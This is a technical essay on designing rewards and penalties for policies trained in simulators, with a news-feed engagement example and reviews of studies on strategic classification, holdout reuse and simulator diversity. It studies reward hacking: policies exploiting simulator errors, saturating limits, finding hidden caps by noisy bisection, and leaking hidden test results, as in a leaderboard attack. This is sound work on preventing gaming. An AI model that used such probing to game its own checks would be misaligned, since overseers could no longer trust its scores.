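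To test this, Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, then trained a small language model on them. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that they had not used in training. These scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The pattern was the same when the high rewards came from nonsensical sequences that the training reward model overrated. But they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

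Neither divergence corrects a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to the KL penalty, which it describes as a last resort because the penalty only limits how far a policy can follow the error. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs succeeded without a KL penalty.

### Choosing the strength

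A penalty's strength matters only relative to the weights in the reward. Under a quadratic penalty of strength k on distance from the average, a quantity with weight w in the reward ends up w/k standard deviations above average. If the designer raises the weight on session length from 1 to 3 and leaves k at 1, sessions go from 1 standard deviation above average to 3. A linear penalty that starts at the cap is less sensitive, since any strength above the weight gives the same result.

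For some rewards, no penalty strength gives a moderate result. Suppose each extra minute adds more than the last, so that the reward for session length is x², and the simulator allows values from 0 to 3. Subtracting a penalty of (k/2)x² leaves (1 − k/2)x². The best value is 3 if k is below 2 and 0 if k is above 2. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a similar problem and use it to argue that a requirement that must hold should be a constraint rather than a fixed penalty. They accept fixed penalties for preferences, and their criticism doesn't cover penalties that apply only to violations.

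They also show how much trial and error a fixed penalty can take. One task required a classifier to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty strengths, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes did. The multiplier gave 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty, and made each run only about 5% slower. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but every attempt takes a full training run.

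The truck experiment shows the same difficulty with a plausibility penalty. Warner and colleagues varied α, the deduction for failing to cause a collision, which determines how much plausibility the search gives up to cause one. Raising α from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. The results at 500 and 5,000 did not fit a smooth trend, so a designer could not have predicted a good value from one or two runs.

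For the news reader, a multiplier on Mahalanobis distance would avoid much of this guesswork. The designer would state the largest acceptable distance, and the multiplier would rise or fall until readers stayed within it. If the quantities were independent and the limit were 4.28, the multiplier would settle at about 3.16. The designer should apply the limit to each reader rather than to the average.

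The designer still has to choose the distance, and one way is to train policies at several distances and score each on a second simulator. If a looser limit raises the score on the training simulator but not on the second, the designer should return to the tighter limit. If both scores rise, the designer should still test the looser policy on real readers at partial strength before relying on it.

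## Randomised and hidden limits

A policy can settle exactly at a fixed limit because the limit is the same for every simulated reader. A designer might try to prevent this by drawing new limits at random for each reader, or by keeping the limits secret. Random limits can keep a policy from pushing as far if the penalty for crossing one is large enough. Keeping a fixed limit secret helps much less, because training reveals it through the reward.

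### Random caps on one quantity

Suppose the designer of the news site draws each reader's session cap uniformly between 1.145 and 2.145, so the average is still 1.645. The simulator clips any session above the cap. Raising the policy's target slightly increases the reward when the cap is above the target and never reduces it, so the expected reward keeps rising until the target reaches 2.145, the highest possible cap.

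Every session then ends at that reader's own cap. The average session is 1.645, and with ten such caps the average total is 16.45, the same as with fixed caps. The randomness makes saturation harder to see, because only a fifth of sessions are within 0.1 of 1.645. To detect it, the designer has to compare each session with that reader's cap.

The policy has a reason to hold back if crossing the cap forfeits the reward. Let the cap be uniform between a and b, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely. A target x below a is safe. Between a and b, the chance that the cap is above x is (b − x)/(b − a), so the expected reward is

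x (b − x) / (b − a)

The slope of this expression is (b − 2x)/(b − a), which is positive below b/2 and negative above it. If b/2 is within the range, the policy chooses b/2. If b/2 is below a, the expected reward falls throughout the range, so the policy chooses a. It therefore always chooses the larger of a and b/2.

For caps between 1.145 and 2.145, b/2 is 1.07, so the policy stops at 1.145 and never forfeits anything. Widening the range to 0 to 3.29, which has the same average, raises the target to 1.645, the old fixed cap, and the policy loses its reward half the time. Among ranges with that average, the lowest target comes from about 1.1 to 2.2, where a and b/2 are equal. A fixed cap of 1.1 would produce the same session length, so randomising the cap doesn't help the designer when there is only one quantity.

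### Several random caps act as a joint limit

Now suppose there are n quantities, each with its own independent cap, uniform between 0 and 1, and that crossing any cap forfeits the whole reward. The policy keeps its total only if every quantity stays below its cap, so the expected reward is

(x₁ + … + xₙ) × (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − xₙ)

Call the sum S and the product of the other factors P. Raising xⱼ by a small amount adds P times that amount, because the total is larger. It also subtracts S × P/(1 − xⱼ) times that amount, because the policy is less likely to keep the total. The two effects balance when

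1 − xⱼ = S

This equation is the same for every quantity, so all the values are equal and S is nx. Then 1 − x = nx, which gives x = 1/(n + 1).

With ten quantities, each stops at one eleventh of its range. If the caps run from 0 to 3.29 standard deviations, each quantity stops at 0.30 and the total is 2.99, compared with 16.45 at the corner.

The sum S makes this a joint constraint. The more reward the policy has gained from the other nine quantities, the more it would lose by crossing the session cap, so it keeps session length lower. If crossing a cap forfeited only that quantity's reward, the problem would split into ten separate ones and each quantity would rise to half its range. Each would also rise to half its range if the designer drew one random number per reader and used it for all ten caps, because once one quantity has been raised, raising the other nine to the same fraction of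 their ranges adds no further risk.

The caps must also be able to fall very low. For caps between a and b, the rule becomes the larger of a and b/(n + 1). With ten caps between 1.145 and 2.145, b/11 is only 0.195, so the policy puts all ten quantities at 1.145, a smaller corner that it can reach without any risk.

The weights also affect which quantities the policy raises. If session length has five times the weight of each of the other nine quantities, the policy raises it to half its range and leaves the others at the average, because none of them adds enough reward to justify the extra risk.

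### The price of random forfeits

Even the best policy against ten random caps between 0 and 3.29 loses its reward for 61% of simulated readers. If real readers' ten quantities are independent, 73% of real readers would cross at least one of these caps, compared with 40% for fixed caps at 1.645. A policy that left readers unchanged would therefore usually appear to fail.

These forfeits also make learning slower. The same behaviour gives a reward of 2.99 with some simulated readers and zero with others, so the standard deviation of the reward is larger than its average. The designer would need about 2,500 simulated readers per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average reward between two such policies.

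The designer can create the same incentive without random draws by multiplying each reader's total by the probability that the reader would have stayed within the random caps. A policy that maximises expected reward has the same best choice either way. For the reader at the old corner, the multiplier is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This soft joint penalty seems better for training than random forfeits.

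### Random rules for people who game them

The closest published research concerns strategic classification, in which people alter their records to get a favourable decision. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider scores from 1 to 100, with 50 or more counting as qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff and each point added to the score subtracts a third, so people will raise their scores by up to two points.

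A cutoff of 52 therefore accepts exactly the qualified people, but those with 50 or 51 have to make an effort to reach it. A lottery can avoid this by accepting a third of people with 49, two-thirds of those with 50 and everyone above that. The benefit of each extra point then equals the effort needed to gain it, so nobody has a reason to change their score. If equal numbers of people have each score, the total loss from the lottery's mistakes is smaller than the total effort that the cutoff requires.

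Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the most efficient random rule leaves everyone reporting their true score. Their results cover only one measured quantity. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, find that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one and can be more accurate. A badly chosen random rule can still do great damage, as the 73% figure shows.

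Random rules also require the decision-maker to commit to them. Once nobody games the lottery, the decision-maker would do better to switch to a plain cutoff of 50, and then the gaming would return. The news site's designer could face a similar temptation. If random caps have stopped the policy from pushing readers to the corner, the forfeits start to look pointless, but if the designer removed them and kept training, the policy would push readers there again.

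Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the measurements instead, because that is easier to commit to. In a simulator the choice makes little difference, since comparing a noisy session length with a fixed cap is the same as comparing the true length with a random cap.

The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) show in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that a risk-averse worker games a pay scheme less when unsure which of two tasks will pay more. Randomising rewards probably wouldn't reduce gaming by the news site's policy, which maximises average reward regardless of risk. If the designer randomised the weights on the ten quantities around an average of 1, the policy would behave as if every weight were 1.

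### Finding a hidden cap by trial

A designer can leave the caps out of the policy's inputs, but they still affect its reward. Under hard clipping, the policy can reach the caps without information about where they are, because overshooting isn't penalised. If the simulator reports clipped values, one large push on all ten quantities reveals every cap at once.

A policy learns less per trial from a forfeit, but it can still find a fixed cap easily. Suppose the session cap is between 0 and 4 and the policy must locate it to within 0.01, which leaves 400 possible intervals. With bisection, the policy tries 2 first, then 1 if the reward vanishes or 3 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range. Nine trials are enough, since log₂ 400 is about 8.6. Finding ten caps one after another, with the other quantities held at the average, takes at most 90 trials.

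Noise raises the number. If each answer is wrong with probability e, it carries only 1 − H(e) bits of information, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give an algorithm that needs about log₂ N divided by this amount to search N intervals, plus smaller terms, and prove that no method can do much better. For the session cap, leaving out the smaller terms, this gives:

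| Answers that are wrong | Trials for one cap | Trials for ten caps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90 |
| 10% | 16 | 160 |
| 30% | 73 | 730 |
| 40% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 45% | 1,200 | 12,000 |

When answers are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, halving the difference between those probabilities quadruples the number of trials needed. Even so, 12,000 trials are few for a policy that trains for millions of steps. Gretta and Price's method also works when answers become less reliable close to the cap, as they would if a reader's session length varied from day to day. The search then finds a value near the cap, which is close enough for the policy.

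Ordinary reinforcement learning needs more trials than bisection, but simulators make many trials possible. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, point out that a simulator allows parallel copies, resets to a chosen state and repeated tries of the same action, none of which a live product allows. One algorithm they discuss runs up to 1,024 copies at once, which would be enough to test all 400 possible values of the session cap in a single batch.

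Redrawing the cap for every reader stops the policy from learning the cap's value, but the policy can still learn the range it is drawn from. The formulas for random caps use only that range, so the policy behaves as it would if the designer had published it.

The penalty must also last long enough. Suppose a reader's cap stays the same for 30 days and crossing it forfeits only that day's reward. A policy with memory can use bisection to find the cap in the first nine days, then stay just below it for the other 21.

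### When secrecy backfires

People can also learn hidden rules from their outcomes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a public effort in Germany to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA from records that people donated. The paper defines the price of opacity as the decision-maker's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it, so a positive price means that secrecy made the decisions worse.

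Small misunderstandings can have large effects because people who game a rule gather close to its boundary. In Braverman and Garg's example, people think the cutoff is 51 when it is 52. The two rules differ only for people who score exactly 51. But qualified people with 50 raise their score to 51, and those with 51 stay there, so the decision-maker rejects both groups. Both would have reached 52 if they had known the cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues found that the "price of opacity" can be large, both in theory and in experiments with loan applications, though it is sometimes negative.

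Changing the rule frequently doesn't necessarily help. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, with each rule counting γ times as much as the one that came after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. A policy trained through several changes of caps could likewise retain behaviour it learned under the old ones.

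By contrast, *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) describes a simulation in which clearer rules can speed up firms' search for profitable behaviour near the legal boundary. But the simulation is built on the assumption that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when rules are clearer, and its numbers don't come from a real industry.

These papers concern people with honest reasons to want a favourable decision, whereas the designer has no obligations to a policy but does want good policies to score well. If a session limit is hidden, a policy that could easily have stayed within it may exceed it and lose its reward for a harmless mistake. If the limit reflects what real readers do, disclosing it makes training easier and reveals little that the policy wouldn't learn in training anyway.

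### Checks that training never touches

Secrecy works better for a check that never affects the reward. The designer could train on one simulator and keep another for a final test, with a rule such as "no more than 1 reader in 200 may have eight or more saturated quantities". The policy can't learn this rule by trial, but the people choosing between policies can pass information about it back into training.

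If the designer trains 20 equally good policies, scores each on the reserved check and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average, purely by luck. The overestimate grows if the designer uses each result to decide what to train next.

Machine-learning competitions show how quickly this can happen. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies leaderboards on Kaggle, which hosts such contests. Entrants submit predicted labels, and the leaderboard scores them against hidden ones. The paper's attack submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the apparent improvement over guessing grows in proportion to √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

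A test of this attack used 4,000 hidden labels. In theory, 1,000 submissions are enough to produce an entry that appears about 61% correct on the leaderboard. On 8,000 labels that the leaderboard never used, the final entry did no better than guessing.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. In the version without settings to tune, the margin is roughly one standard error of the difference. Each success makes the next one harder, so the attack's gain grows only with the square root of log k, where k is the number of submissions. At 1,000 submissions, log k is about 7.

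Ordinary use leaked far less information than the attack did. In a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, and the Ladder would have ranked the leading entries in almost the same order. A team that compares a few policies by hand is probably more like those entrants, while an automated search that adjusts training settings to raise the reserved score is closer to the attack.

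*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to limit leakage. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the reserved data. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree; otherwise, it returns a deliberately noisy figure. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the reserved data, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

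They also give a rule for pass-or-fail answers. If a check has probability β of wrongly passing a policy chosen in advance, then the probability that it wrongly passes the policy the designer chooses after k answers is at most 2ᵏ × β, because there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers and each could lead the designer to a different policy. With β at one in a million, the bound is about 1 in 1,000 after ten answers, and after 20 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. But if the designer stops at the first failure, 20 answers can form only 21 sequences, and the bound is 21 in a million.

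These guarantees cover chance variation in the sample but not errors in the check itself. If the reserved simulator predicts readers' behaviour incorrectly, a policy can pass the check without gaming it and still fail with real people.

### Varying the whole simulator

A designer can vary how simulated readers behave as well as their caps. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. They change properties such as friction, mass and lighting from run to run so that a policy can't depend on any one setting. They hope the real world will then look like one more variation, which requires the random range to include something close to reality.

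Varying the simulator during training reduces the average reward a policy can get from exploiting an error that only one simulator has. Suppose a trick adds 3 to the reward in one of ten simulators and subtracts 0.5 in each of the others. A policy trained only on the first simulator would learn to use the trick, but one trained equally on all ten would lose 0.15 on average if it used the trick everywhere. However, if the policy can tell which simulator it is facing, perhaps from the simulated user's phrasing, it can use the trick only where it works.

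*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that variation helps with simulated users. Yu and colleagues attribute poor results with new users to what they call simulator collapse. A language model playing a user tends to repeat its most typical response, which researchers call mode collapse, and the policy then learns a narrow strategy that exploits this response. The paper describes this process formally and tests it.

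Suppose 60% of people give to charity only after an emotional appeal and 40% only after hearing facts. A persuader who always appeals to emotion succeeds with 60% of people, and one who first asks what matters to them succeeds with 80%. If a simulator plays the emotional type 95% of the time, always appealing to emotion succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and beats asking first. A policy optimised against this simulator would therefore learn the approach that works less well on real people, even though the simulator is right about which type is most common.

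Yu and colleagues' first remedy is to generate the simulator's replies with verbalised sampling. In this technique, described by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a language model lists several different responses with a probability for each, and the simulator draws its reply from that list. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes mode collapse largely to training on human ratings, which tend to favour familiar text. Raising the temperature, as Zeng and colleagues did, only makes the model's existing choices more random.

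The second remedy is co-training, in which the policy trains with a population of simulators that also learn. A strategy that depends on one simulator's habit then has to work on the others too, and the habit may change during training.

Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on persuading people to donate, customer service and a cooperation benchmark. Compared with training on a single simulator, verbalised sampling raised success with unseen simulators by up to 9%, and co-training raised it by up to 14%. A study with real users found similar gains. Both remedies also preserved variety in the policy's own behaviour, which training on a single simulator reduced.

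The human study makes this much better evidence than a test on new simulators alone. But the percentages are the largest gains, not the averages. Beating a policy trained on one simulator also doesn't show that exploitation has stopped, and the experiments measured success rather than how many limits the simulated users reached.

*MIMESIS* showed that a single frozen simulator can still train good agents if it is realistic. This probably works because learning from human conversations gives the simulator some of the variety that an ordinary role-playing model lacks.

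### Errors that every simulator shares

If a trick works in all ten simulators, training on all of them doesn't dilute its reward. If the simulators' errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten simulators reduces the typical error by only 26%, and averaging any number can't reduce it by more than 29%.

Simulators built from language models probably share errors, because developers train most of these models to be helpful assistants. Google Research's *ConvApparel* lists unreasonable patience and unrealistic knowledge among the resulting faults. *Flipping the Dialogue* found that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o's success rate in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the paper's purpose-built user models replaced the usual role-playing models.

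Mixing models from several companies, as Zeng and colleagues suggest for future work, could produce simulated users who phrase things differently but are all too patient. Co-training might not remove this fault either, unless human data keeps the simulators realistic as they learn. Zeng and colleagues also suggest adding interruptions and imperfect behaviour, which addresses the fault more directly. On the news site, for example, the designer could make some simulated readers leave after five minutes however good the feed is.

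Varying the simulator also doesn't remove the incentive to push every quantity to its limit. If all ten quantities can rise together in every simulator, the reward is highest at those limits, both in each simulator and on average. The set needs to include simulators in which the quantities compete, such as one where readers who visit more often shorten each visit. The designer can use trials with real readers to decide how strong that competition should be, because comparing simulators that all leave it out won't reveal the error.
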